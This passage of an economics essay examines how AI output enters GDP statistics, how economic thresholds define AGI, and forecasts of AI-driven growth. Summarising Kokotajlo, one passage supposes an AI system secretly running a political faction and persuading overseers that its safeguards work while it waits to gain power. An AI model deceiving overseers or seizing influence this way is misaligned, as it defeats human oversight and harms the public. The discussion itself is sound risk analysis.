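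Corrado supports more detailed data but disagrees with Coyle and Poquiz about priorities. They say that total factor productivity reveals little about how AI produces a gain. Corrado replies that it will still capture the cost reductions, as it did for earlier technologies. The furniture maker example supports both views. The economy makes the same tables with less labour, so productivity rises, but the figure doesn't show that the gain came from HR.

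Corrado would add statistics by business function, which covers activities a company needs whether it does them itself or buys them from others, such as marketing, management or transport. This would help when a company brings HR work in-house, because HR would still appear as a category after the contract ended.

A separate category for AI software would help less. The 2025 revision of the international guidelines for national accounts recommends one, but Corrado considers it almost useless already because companies are building AI into search engines and office programs that statisticians classify under other headings.

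### An AI economy on its own island

Korinek and McKelvey try to show the AI sector as a whole, including activity that official statistics spread across cloud computing, software and other industries. They imagine that every American data centre and AI laboratory stands on an island. The island imports electricity and human labour from the rest of the economy, exports AI services to it, and invests in training new models. Its GDP is the value of its exports and model training minus the value of the imports used to produce them. New chips count as both an import and an investment, so they cancel out in this calculation.

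The estimates start from data centres' electricity use. Korinek and McKelvey convert this into chip time using Epoch AI data on which chips the centres contain and how much power each type needs. They then value that time at the lowest contract rental rate they could find for each type of chip. Because this method measures computing rather than sales, it includes the work AI does for people who pay nothing. A separate estimate based on chip sales gives similar results after adjustment for its worldwide coverage.

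| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Nominal AI GDP | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| Real AI GDP in 2023 dollars | $42 billion | $1,132 billion | $31,213 billion |

The last row depends mainly on the deflator for inference, which means running finished models for users. Korinek and McKelvey group the models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by level of performance and record the lowest price per token in each group. A chained Fisher index of these prices falls by about 97 percent a year, or 35-fold. Models' answers have also been getting longer, with the number of tokens per answer growing about 2.2-fold a year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives a 16-fold annual fall in the price of AI output, or 94 percent. For model training, Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate that the computing needed to reach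 a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year.

The island therefore exports far more each year for a modest increase in income. Korinek and McKelvey compare this to what the economist Jagdish Bhagwati called immiserizing growth, in which a country produces more but loses the gain because the price of its exports collapses. The comparison is loose, since the island's income more than doubled in 2025.

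American GDP was about $28 trillion in 2023 and perhaps $29 trillion in 2025 at 2023 prices. Real AI GDP, at $31 trillion, exceeds the GDP of the whole economy because it values the AI output of 2025 at roughly what it would have cost in 2023. Nobody could have afforded that much AI at that price, and most buyers would not have wanted it.

Chained amounts don't add up to a total, and the ratio of AI GDP to American GDP also depends on the reference year. In 2024 dollars, AI GDP in 2025 was about $2.8 trillion, or roughly a tenth of American GDP. In 2025 dollars, it was $251 billion, or about 0.8 percent, the same as farming's share in 2023. Only the 0.8 percent compares AI's income with everyone else's at the prices people paid. The $31 trillion is useful only for calculating growth, which was 744-fold over two years by this index.

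Korinek and McKelvey also estimate that American growth would have been at most 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if these quality improvements had passed fully into final products. The 2025 figure looks high even for an upper bound. The Törnqvist method multiplies AI GDP's average share of total GDP over 2024 and 2025, about 0.6 percent, by the log growth of real AI GDP, 3.3, which gives about 2 points. The difference could come from using a Fisher index with annual links, which exaggerates growth when prices fall this fast.

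### Three deflators for the same spending

Spending on AI computing rose by 142 percent in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of all computing goes to inference every year, which implies that spending on inference grew at the same rate. The table compares the real growth implied by their deflator with that implied by Zhu's results, in which the log price falls each year by 0.51 (hedonic) or 0.07 (matched-model).

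| Deflator | Annual fall in price | Real growth of inference | Contribution to GDP growth if final buyers bought all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey, fixed performance | 16-fold | 39-fold | 1.4 points |
| Zhu, hedonic | 1.67-fold | 4.0-fold | 0.5 points |
| Zhu, matched models | 1.07-fold | 2.6-fold | 0.4 points |

The hedonic figure has a wide margin of error. Zhu's 95 percent interval for the price decline implies real growth between 2.7-fold and 5.9-fold, still far below 39-fold.

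The periods don't match exactly. The spending figures compare 2025 with 2024, and the 94 percent is a trend over several years. Zhu's rates cover January 2025 to July 2026, including seven months in which the hedonic index hardly moved. Zhu also uses list prices, so if large customers negotiated bigger discounts over time, the prices they paid fell faster than the index.

None of the three results can be called the growth of AI's work without further evidence. The 39-fold figure assumes that buyers switch to the cheapest adequate model, though Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that people often use an unnecessarily powerful model for a simple task. It also assumes that benchmark scores reflect what the work is worth to buyers. The 2.6-fold figure assumes that a new model is no better value than an old one at the same price, which is even less plausible.

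The last column multiplies real growth, in logs, by AI services' average share of GDP over the two years, which is just under 0.4 percent. Changing the deflator alters the growth of inference fifteenfold, but alters the possible contribution to GDP growth by only one percentage point. That point would appear in official GDP only to the extent that statisticians recorded lower prices or better quality for the wills, tables and medical scans that people buy.

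## Economic thresholds for artificial general intelligence

The choice of prices and years can also decide whether an AI system counts as AGI, because several definitions set an economic threshold. Most of these thresholds are based on the work AI can do, and others on growth or profit. Some of the definitions are for related terms, such as "transformative AI", which people also use to mark the point at which AI changes the economy as a whole.

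### "Most economically valuable work"

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours, wages or spending, or whether the work is that of 2018, of today, or of an economy that already has AGI. Depending on the reading, AI in the two-work economy is well above a 50 percent threshold (a 91 percent share at old prices), exactly at it (50 percent base-year coverage) or far below it (9 percent of current spending).

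This vagueness became a practical matter in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Reporters disagreed about whose claim this was. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI, while *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) attributed the claim to the company and quoted the charter.

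OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Nobody can convert such scores into a share of economic work. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks. Astra completes 21 percent of the paid projects in the Remote Labor Index, which is well short of "most", though the index covers only freelance work.

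### Fixing the year

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, chose a definition that includes a date. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) describes transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky adds three more detailed conditions, any one of which is enough. One is that AI does everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. Another is that an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives the transition directly.

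The remaining condition is that AI systems can perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs "and/or" more than half of its wages. This is base-year coverage with two extra requirements: the systems must work unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. The "and/or" matters because AI could meet one threshold without meeting the other. If the best-paid 30 percent of jobs received 60 percent of all wages, AI that could do only those jobs would pass on wages alone.

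In the two-work economy, coverage is exactly 50 percent, so AI just misses Karnofsky's threshold of more than 50 percent. If AI could also do some of the nurses' paperwork, it would pass the threshold, and would still do so if the price of the automated work later fell.

Farm machinery would pass on value in a version of the test with 1820 as its base year, since machines now do about 97 percent of the work that then occupied seven in ten Americans. But it would fail on autonomy, because most tractors need a driver, while Karnofsky requires AI to work unaided and OpenAI requires it to be autonomous.

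Tom Davidson's Open Philanthropy report on the speed of AI progress weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. A companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, uses 2022. Davidson considers only cognitive tasks and defines AGI as AI that could readily perform all of them as well as a human professional. The report measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of these tasks to AGI. Davidson calls the 20 percent starting point fairly arbitrary, but notes that one success, such as driving, might account for 5 percent, and that at 50 percent AI might already be transforming the economy.

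Here, "readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. A task counts as "automated" only if there is also enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does it.

Davidson's cognitive tasks include everything people could do remotely and everything the brain does on site, such as a plumber working out why a joint is leaking. Suppose this on-site thinking accounts for 10 of the 50 units of hands-on work in the two-work economy. Cognitive work then totals 60 units, and AI can do 50 of them, or 83 percent. That is far above the 20 percent mark but short of AGI.

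Davidson calculates that automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year, because world GDP is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it pays for labour. Davidson acknowledges that the Baumol effect would then shrink the share of GDP paid for the automated tasks, without undoing the gain.

Davidson also reasons in the opposite direction, concluding from estimates of a $10 billion to $100 billion AI market that AI could automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks. That may well have been true at the time, but revenue is a poor guide to what AI can do once prices fall. In the two-work economy, AI firms can do half of the work, but they take in only 5 units of money, a twentieth of what all work cost before AI.

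### Growth as the yardstick

Other thresholds use the growth rate of the economy. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who describes transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. The world economy grows by about 3 percent a year, so her threshold is about 30 percent. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19 percent a year. In the forum series *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, ParrotRobot (2025), an engineer who builds AI systems, writes that "explosive" growth starts at 30 percent a year in work by Davidson and by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

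Cheap desk work raises output in the two-work economy by 82 percent. If that takes two years, output grows 35 percent a year, which passes the 30 percent threshold. Growth then stops, because even free desk work could raise output only another 10 percent. AI would no longer meet the threshold, even though it had lost no ability. If the same change takes ten years, growth is about 6 percent a year and AI never meets the threshold. Output can't double at all unless the displaced desk workers take up hands-on work, so there is no four-year doubling either.

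Measured growth also depends on the price index. Over the same two years, growth would be 135 percent a year at pre-AI prices and 4 percent at post-AI prices, so an economist could put the economy above or below the threshold by choosing the base year.

The mechanization of American farming would not have met any growth threshold. Machines took over the country's largest occupation gradually, over more than a century, so the economy never grew by anything like 30 percent a year during that time.

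### A hundred billion dollars

A dollar threshold looks easier to check, and OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on one. Their 2019 partnership covered only "pre-AGI" technology, so they needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording over seven years. In December 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement linked AGI to systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's article on that report, *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, adds that the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

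The companies have since dropped the arrangement. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Under terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, the payments continue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies. Quartz (2026) reports that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI. Brockman's statement four months later therefore did not affect these payments.

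The profit from AI depends as much on competition as on the AI's ability. Suppose it costs AI firms 0.01 to produce a unit of desk work. If they compete, the price falls to 0.01 and they sell 500 units for no profit. If a single firm controls the technology and charges just under the human price of 1, it sells about 50 units and makes a profit of nearly 50. The AI is the same in both cases, but the public gets ten times as much work from it when firms compete.

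A company can also reach a fixed total by accumulating profits over many years. A tractor maker that earned $5 billion a year would reach $100 billion after 20 years. A later fall in price wouldn't erase profits already earned, but the reported wording concerns the *ability* to generate the profits, which a company could lose as soon as a rival undercut it.

The table applies the thresholds to both cases. It adds a spending-share threshold of 50 percent, which is one way to read OpenAI's definition.

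| Threshold | Two-work economy | American farming since 1820 | Can AI meet it and later miss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of base-year work (Karnofsky) | On the line, at 50% | Passes by value, fails because machines need operators | Not through falling prices |
| All cognitive tasks, at 2020 values (Open Philanthropy) | Missed, at 83% | Missed | Not through falling prices |
| More than half of current spending | Missed, at 9% | Missed, at 0.8% | Yes, when AI gets cheaper |
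| Growth of 30% a year | Met briefly if the change takes two years, missed if it takes ten | Missed | Yes, when the transition ends |
| Profits of $100 billion | Depends on competition | A large manufacturer could meet it in time | Yes, if "ability" is what counts |

AI's share of spending can fall as AI gets cheaper. Suppose desk work made up 60 percent of spending before AI, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. If AI took over that work at just under the human price, it would at first account for 60 percent of spending. Once the price had fallen by 56 percent, its share would be below half. If the threshold for AGI were half of spending, the system would no longer qualify, even though it could still do the same work.

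### Old values or new ones?

Some people still defend measuring AI's share after prices have adjusted. On the forum LessWrong, ParrotRobot complained that OpenAI had been "painfully vague" and gave English farming as an example. More than half of people in England used to work in agriculture, yet it would make no sense to say that farm machines outperform people at most economically valuable work. ParrotRobot would therefore use the term AGI only if AI could still perform more than half of valuable work after the economy had adjusted. AI's income would then exceed half of GDP, and labour's would be far below half.

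A user called robo preferred to weight work by today's values. Suppose someone in 1800 could telephone 2025 and ask what share of the economy was devoted to mechanised farming, and what share to top hats. Both answers would be tiny, and the caller would conclude that neither would matter much to humanity. Weights from 1800 would have shown the difference, because farming then occupied a large part of the population and hat-making did not. Robo worried about a future in which AI can do any remote job for almost nothing while manual work by humans remains valuable. The two-work economy is a version of that future, and AI's 9 percent share of spending does not show that half of the old jobs are gone.

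ParrotRobot answered that people in such a world would not say they had AGI, because they would see that AI could not yet do most of what they did all day. With fixed values, the threshold could also be met in a case that hardly anyone would call AGI. People might automate half of today's tasks over fifty years by using more and more of the current kinds of software, and to them it would feel like normal economic growth.

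This is the best argument against fixed values. Davidson makes a similar point in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, estimating that people may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks of 1700 by methods that come nowhere near automating all of them. But the problem comes from combining an old base year with a threshold of one-half. Davidson's threshold of 100 percent avoids it, and a later base year would also help. If people automated half of all tasks over fifty years at a steady rate, machines would never have taken over more than 13 percent of the work people were doing ten years earlier.

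ParrotRobot's own definition has a problem that the exchange did not raise. ParrotRobot says that in a simple model with a continuum of tasks, an AI income above half of GDP corresponds to AI doing more than half of the tasks. That is true when σ is 1, because every task then keeps its share of spending. When σ is below 1, machines can do more than half of the tasks and still receive less than half of the income. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines performed 81 percent of tasks in American private business in 2023 and received 42 percent of the income. Machines would have passed the task threshold decades ago but would still be below the income threshold.

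Togelius (2024) rejects both versions in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, arguing that if a technology outperforms people at most valuable work, that work will become less valuable and people will find something else to do. A thousand years ago, nobody could have imagined the jobs of rheumatologist or financial controller. Togelius considers it preposterous to claim that a technology would also outperform people at the work they invent in response to it.

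Togelius also imagines taking a language model back to the distant past, with a computer and a large battery. It could give advice, but it couldn't milk the cows or bring in the harvest, and the economy of the time could support only a few advisers. An economic definition of AGI therefore depends on the time and culture, which he takes as one more sign that AGI is a useless concept.

The time-machine argument is right that the economic weight of different kinds of work changes over time. A language model could do very little of the work of 1820, when most Americans farmed. But this is a problem only for definitions that don't specify a year, and Karnofsky's does. The claim about new work is a prediction about AI, and past machines are weak evidence for it because a machine like a reaper couldn't learn a new occupation. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI system that could do all current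 remote work could probably learn new kinds as they appear.

"Valuable" is also ambiguous in this argument, because it can refer to one more unit of work or to all of the work together. Abundant desk work has a low price per unit because one unit more or less hardly matters, but its total value is large. With σ at 0.5, an economy with no desk work would produce nothing, however much hands-on work it had. Work can therefore lose its market value in Togelius's sense and still be essential to production.

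### When AI can do all the essential work

In the two-work economy, AI's share of spending shrinks because people still do something that everyone needs. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies what happens when no such work is left. Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to turn computing power (compute) into every kind of useful work, including physical work done through machines. He assumes that each kind of work eventually requires only a finite amount of compute and that total compute grows without limit.

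Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Possible examples are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without limiting growth, and Restrepo suggests that hospitality, literature and academic economics may be examples. As compute becomes plentiful, the economy automates all bottleneck work, but it may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

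The effect on wages follows from a comparison of costs. If α units of compute can do what a worker does in an hour, employing the worker saves α units of compute, and nobody will pay more than those units are worth. So wages have a ceiling, while total output keeps growing with the supply of compute. If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the total amount of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Labour's share of GDP is H/(Q + H). Since H is fixed and Q grows without limit, labour's share tends to zero and compute's share to 100 percent. Workers need not become poorer. If compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages are at least as high as before AGI.

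A spending threshold would therefore work in the very long run, because AI's share would pass one-half and stay above it. Before then, the threshold could be misleading. In the two-work economy, AI's share would fall from 50 to 9 percent as desk work got cheaper, then rise to 100 percent if AI learned all the hands-on work as well. At a hundredth of the human price, AI accounts for half of current spending only after taking over 91 percent of the original work, so the threshold would be reached only when automation was nearly complete and would miss most of the earlier changes.

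A threshold based on labour's share could also be reached very late. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform 10²¹ operations a second, and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains at the lower figure come to 8 × 10²⁵. By the formula, compute would have to grow 80,000-fold before labour's share fell to one-half, even if someone discovered how to build AGI tomorrow. This figure is rough because the estimate for computers dates from 2023, AI may need far fewer operations than a brain for the same job, and the formula describes an economy that has already automated its bottlenecks.

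Most of the disagreement about the end point is about whether humans will keep doing any bottleneck work. If people always keep 3 percent of tasks and those tasks are essential, spending moves towards them and the machines' share falls to zero, as in one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations. If those tasks are supplementary, the machines' share rises to 100 percent. Nobody can tell in advance which tasks will be essential. Restrepo suggests that the arts may be supplementary, but in Trammell's string quartet example, people who have plenty of food spend nearly all their money on music.

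Restrepo responds that enough compute can make up for any lack of human touch. A system that imitates the world's best therapists, has complete information about the patient and works without fatigue might be expensive to run, but few people would insist on a human therapist instead. This seems plausible for medical care, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so when people are paying for someone's presence, as they often do at a concert or a wedding.

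### What AI could do and what people use it for

Restrepo distinguishes between what can be automated and what people choose to automate. Even after AGI arrives, it may make sense to leave a task to people and use scarce compute elsewhere. Karnofsky's and Davidson's thresholds also concern what AI can do, whereas spending, profit and measured growth depend on how people use it. Cotra's definition falls between these two kinds of measure because it is the growth rate that would result if people used the software wherever it was profitable.

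The gap between what AI can do and what it is used for could last for years. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI will need about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. If AI does what its developers intend, its use might take about ten years to spread from 20 to more than 95 percent of economic tasks. Companies are slow to adopt new technology, workers whose jobs are at risk will resist it, and people will rightly hesitate to hand over important decisions. AI companies may also prefer to use their best models for their own research. If both processes began together, AI would be able to do every cognitive task about seven years before it did nearly all of them.

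Kokotajlo considers GDP a poor warning signal because of this delay. For anyone trying to reduce the risks of AI, the important moment is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to influence the outcome. Advances in AI would lead to both this point and faster growth, but after different delays, and Kokotajlo sees no reason why the two should coincide.

The point of no return could come before AI accelerates the world economy, in several ways. Accelerating the economy means automating many jobs, which requires AI that is cheaper than people, along with new products and factories. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day could not do this, but it might be able to run a political faction from behind the scenes. It might not have to seize power if it could persuade those in charge that its safeguards worked and its critics were paranoid, since it could then wait.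 Rival governments might also keep their best systems to themselves, or AI propaganda might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer solve the safety problems.

One of Kokotajlo's scenarios also poses a problem for thresholds based on ability. In it, an AI system is as capable as a person but costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system would fail Karnofsky's condition on work because it costs far more than an employee, and Davidson's because few organisations could profit from it. It would count as artificial general intelligence only under a definition without a cost limit.

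Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a historical precedent. By 1700, they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on its old trend and did not accelerate strongly until about 1850. The example shows that power can shift long before GDP does. It is weaker as a guide to AI because the ships that carried the conquerors were a different technology from the steam engines that later raised growth. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy and suggests that computers and the internet might correspond to the ships, and AI to the steam engine.

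One objection is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so economic growth should speed up somewhat before a catastrophe happens. Kokotajlo replies that growth would speed up noticeably only after AI had automated an unusually large part of human work, perhaps 30 percent, and by then AI might be able to cause a catastrophe in at least one way. Another suggestion is to track the market value of AI companies, which Kokotajlo accepts as a significantly better measure than world GDP.

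Davidson thinks AI will probably have large economic effects before it could disempower humanity, and gives about a 15 percent chance that it will add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy by then. AI could add that much by automating only about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, and Davidson expects it to be capable of more than 60 percent, and probably more than 85 percent, before it becomes that dangerous. Economic effects are also more likely to come first because companies train AI to do valuable work, while many people are trying to stop it from taking over.

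This is a good reason to expect visible revenue before a catastrophe, but it doesn't make GDP growth a useful warning signal. Three trillion dollars is about 3 percent of world GDP, or one year of ordinary growth. Spread over three years, it would raise the growth rate by about one percentage point, far too little to reach Cotra's or Christiano's thresholds. Davidson could be right about the $3 trillion, and Kokotajlo could also be right that GDP would provide little warning.

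Law could further widen the gap between what AI can do and its measured economic effect. The short forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* considers the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing housing or medicine. Very capable AI might then exist without making everybody rich, and the same rules might not stop people from using it for safety research. The post suggests looking for measures that would have shown computers replacing typists. GDP barely registered that change, but a yearly comparison of typists' tasks with what computers could do would have revealed it.

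## Forecasts of growth and automation

A forecast of AI's effect on growth needs an estimate of how much work AI will take over and a weight for that work. Forecasters usually defend the estimate at length and say little about the weight. They may use each task's share of costs before AI arrived, or build a model in which the shares change with prices. If they are forecasting official GDP, they leave the choice of weight to statisticians.

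### A low early estimate

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* applies Hulten's theorem, multiplying the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving.

Acemoglu started from ratings of which tasks language models could speed up, which covered 19.9 percent of the economy by value. A study of computer vision suggested that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of such tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of the economy. In experiments with early AI assistants, the average saving was 27 percent of labour costs. Labour makes up about 53 percent of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4 percent. Total factor productivity (TFP) therefore rises by

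0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or 0.66 percent over a decade. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put this at around 0.07 percentage points a year and call it the most sceptical view in the literature. They also cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who started from similar task ratings and estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, depending on how many tasks firms can automate profitably and how widely they adopt AI.

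Later evidence has weakened the 23 percent figure most. It is a limit based on what was profitable in 2024, and it goes out of date quickly because the price of AI at a given level of performance falls several-fold a year. The 27 percent saving also looks dated, since it comes from people working alongside early chatbots. GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals in 84.9 percent of GDPval comparisons, and a firm that can hand over such a task completely saves most of the labour cost. But the best models still fail on nearly four-fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so it would be wrong to assume a saving that large for much paid work. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

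| Assumption | Share of economy affected | Cost saving | TFP gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.07 points |
| All the rated tasks become profitable to automate | 19.9% | 14.4% | 0.3 points |
| AI also removes their entire labour cost | 19.9% | 53% | 1.0 point |

Even the last row leaves out new kinds of work, faster scientific research and tasks that the ratings missed. It also assumes that firms complete the change within ten years. Slow adoption is the best remaining argument for a low number. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35 percent of American work hours in 2024, and the economists they surveyed expected that share to reach only about 10 percent by 2030.

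The calculation weights AI's work by its share of the economy before AI, which is reasonable for a saving of 14 percent on a twentieth of all costs but much less reliable for large savings. In the two-work economy, multiplying the initial share by the saving gives 0.5 × 0.99, so the old basket of work becomes 49.5 percent cheaper. But buyers can also switch towards the cheap work. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, the cost of keeping them as well off as before falls by 70 percent. Applying the 50 percent share to each small step of the price's fall to a hundredth would instead give 90 percent. Anyone who updates the inputs to describe much stronger AI therefore needs to update the weights too.

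### Automated and human tasks in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation model that updates the economic weights of tasks as automation proceeds. Investment pays for chips and for research that improves hardware and software. Training larger AI systems raises the fraction of tasks that AI can do, and the remaining computing power runs "digital workers" on those tasks. Part of the resulting output is reinvested in AI.

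The fraction of tasks that are automated rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If full automation takes 100,000 times as much compute as automating the first task, each tenfold increase in compute automates a fifth of the tasks that people did before automation began.

On each automated task i, the work done is Lᵢ + Nᵢ, where L is human workers and N is digital workers. On the others it is Lᵢ alone. The model combines all the tasks into one labour input,

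T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where Tᵢ is the amount of task i. It allows only values of σ below 1, so plentiful work on one task can't fully make up for scarce work on another. Final output is

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ,

where K is ordinary capital, F is a resource in fixed supply such as land, and A is the level of other technology, which the model holds constant. The exponents α and μ determine how much K and F matter.

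Suppose AI does a fraction f of the tasks and digital workers are unlimited. If displaced workers stop working, Jones and Tonetti's ceiling applies to the labour input, with f in place of the spending share s. If displaced workers spread evenly over the remaining tasks, which is GATE's other option, the ceiling is 1/(1−f) times higher. The table gives both ceilings, with the second in brackets.

| Tasks automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
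|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 (2.7) | 2 (4) | 16 (32) |
| 90% | 2.7 (27) | 10 (100) | 10,000 (100,000) |

If the share of tasks automated rises from 50 to 90 percent over ten years and displaced workers stay idle, the ceiling on the labour input rises by 7 percent a year when σ is 0.3, by 17 percent when it is 0.5, and by 90 percent when it is 0.8. Output would respond less at first, because ordinary capital takes time to build. Still, growth forecasts that assume the same tasks are automated each year could differ more than tenfold because they use different values of σ.

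The elasticity σ matters less as automation nears completion. Once AI can do every task, investment can expand all of them together, and no human task holds the others back. Output then grows roughly in proportion to accumulated machines, unless the fixed resource F becomes the limit. A low σ therefore mostly delays growth until automation is almost complete.

Epoch AI lists simplifications that bias GATE's results in both directions. The model leaves out AI's effect on general research, which could make its forecasts too low. It also assumes that a benevolent planner chooses all investment, which could make them too high, although users can reduce the planner's estimate of the returns to research.

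Two other simplifications in GATE matter more for the question of weights. The set of tasks never changes, and demand doesn't shift as people get richer. Real output in the model therefore doesn't depend on the order of events. If AI brings new products and people's tastes change as they get richer, official GDP could grow at a different rate from GATE's Y, even if the model predicts automation perfectly.

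### Explosive growth as statisticians would measure it

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews three arguments for expecting growth about ten times faster than today's and nine against. It defines growth as explosive if real world output in some year exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. The comparison is with the earlier peak so that a recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

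The definition also deals with the objection that AI might transform the economy without showing up in GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu define "economic output" as the figures that statistical agencies produce under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies. The agencies must include new product varieties and collect data often enough. A boom that good official statistics miss would therefore not count as explosive growth, and neither would a false jump in the figures caused by a failing agency.

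This makes the forecast easier to check, but it doesn't make the index neutral. More frequent data would remove most of the error that annual links cause when prices collapse, but not path dependence, which arises in Trammell's string quartet example even with perfect data. Measuring world output also requires converting national figures into a common currency, and the definition doesn't include a method for doing so.

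One of the arguments in favour shows why Erdil and Besiroglu take such growth seriously. Suppose an AI worker can replace an average American worker, and the economy invests a fraction s of its output in more AI workers and ordinary capital. In their model, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs no more than

s^(10/7) × $150,000.

At 2023-era hardware prices, matching a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power, 10¹⁵ operations a second, would cost about $15,000 per AI worker. An investment rate of 20 percent, within the normal range for rich countries, would then be enough. If depreciation is negligible, halving the cost of an AI worker would raise the growth rate by about 60 percent. The calculation assumes one kind of output and AI that replaces people everywhere, so there is no slow-growing work for a price index to weight heavily.

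Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will occur by the end of the century. They caution against confidence in this estimate because it relies on growth models applied far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

### A survey of 560 people

Karger and colleagues asked people directly about growth. Their survey for the Forecasting Research Institute ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

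Respondents considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. With slow progress, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. With moderate progress, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take that person up to five days, and robots can load a dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people can. With rapid progress, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory.

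The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than a 2025 professional's salary for the same time. Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

The table shows median forecasts of annual US real GDP growth. The overall columns reflect everything respondents believed about AI and the rest of the economy.

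| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The often-quoted median growth forecasts of 3.5 percent from economists and 5.3 percent from AI experts are for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress. A quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10 percent or more under those conditions, while the middle half of economists' forecasts ranged from 3 to 4.5 percent. Even the economists' overall forecast for 2025–29 was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected.

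The question referred to the BEA's chained index of real GDP, which the St. Louis Fed republishes in its FRED database. Respondents read in the instructions that real GDP removes inflation and captures changes in actual output, with no mention of weights. The interface displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to those rates.

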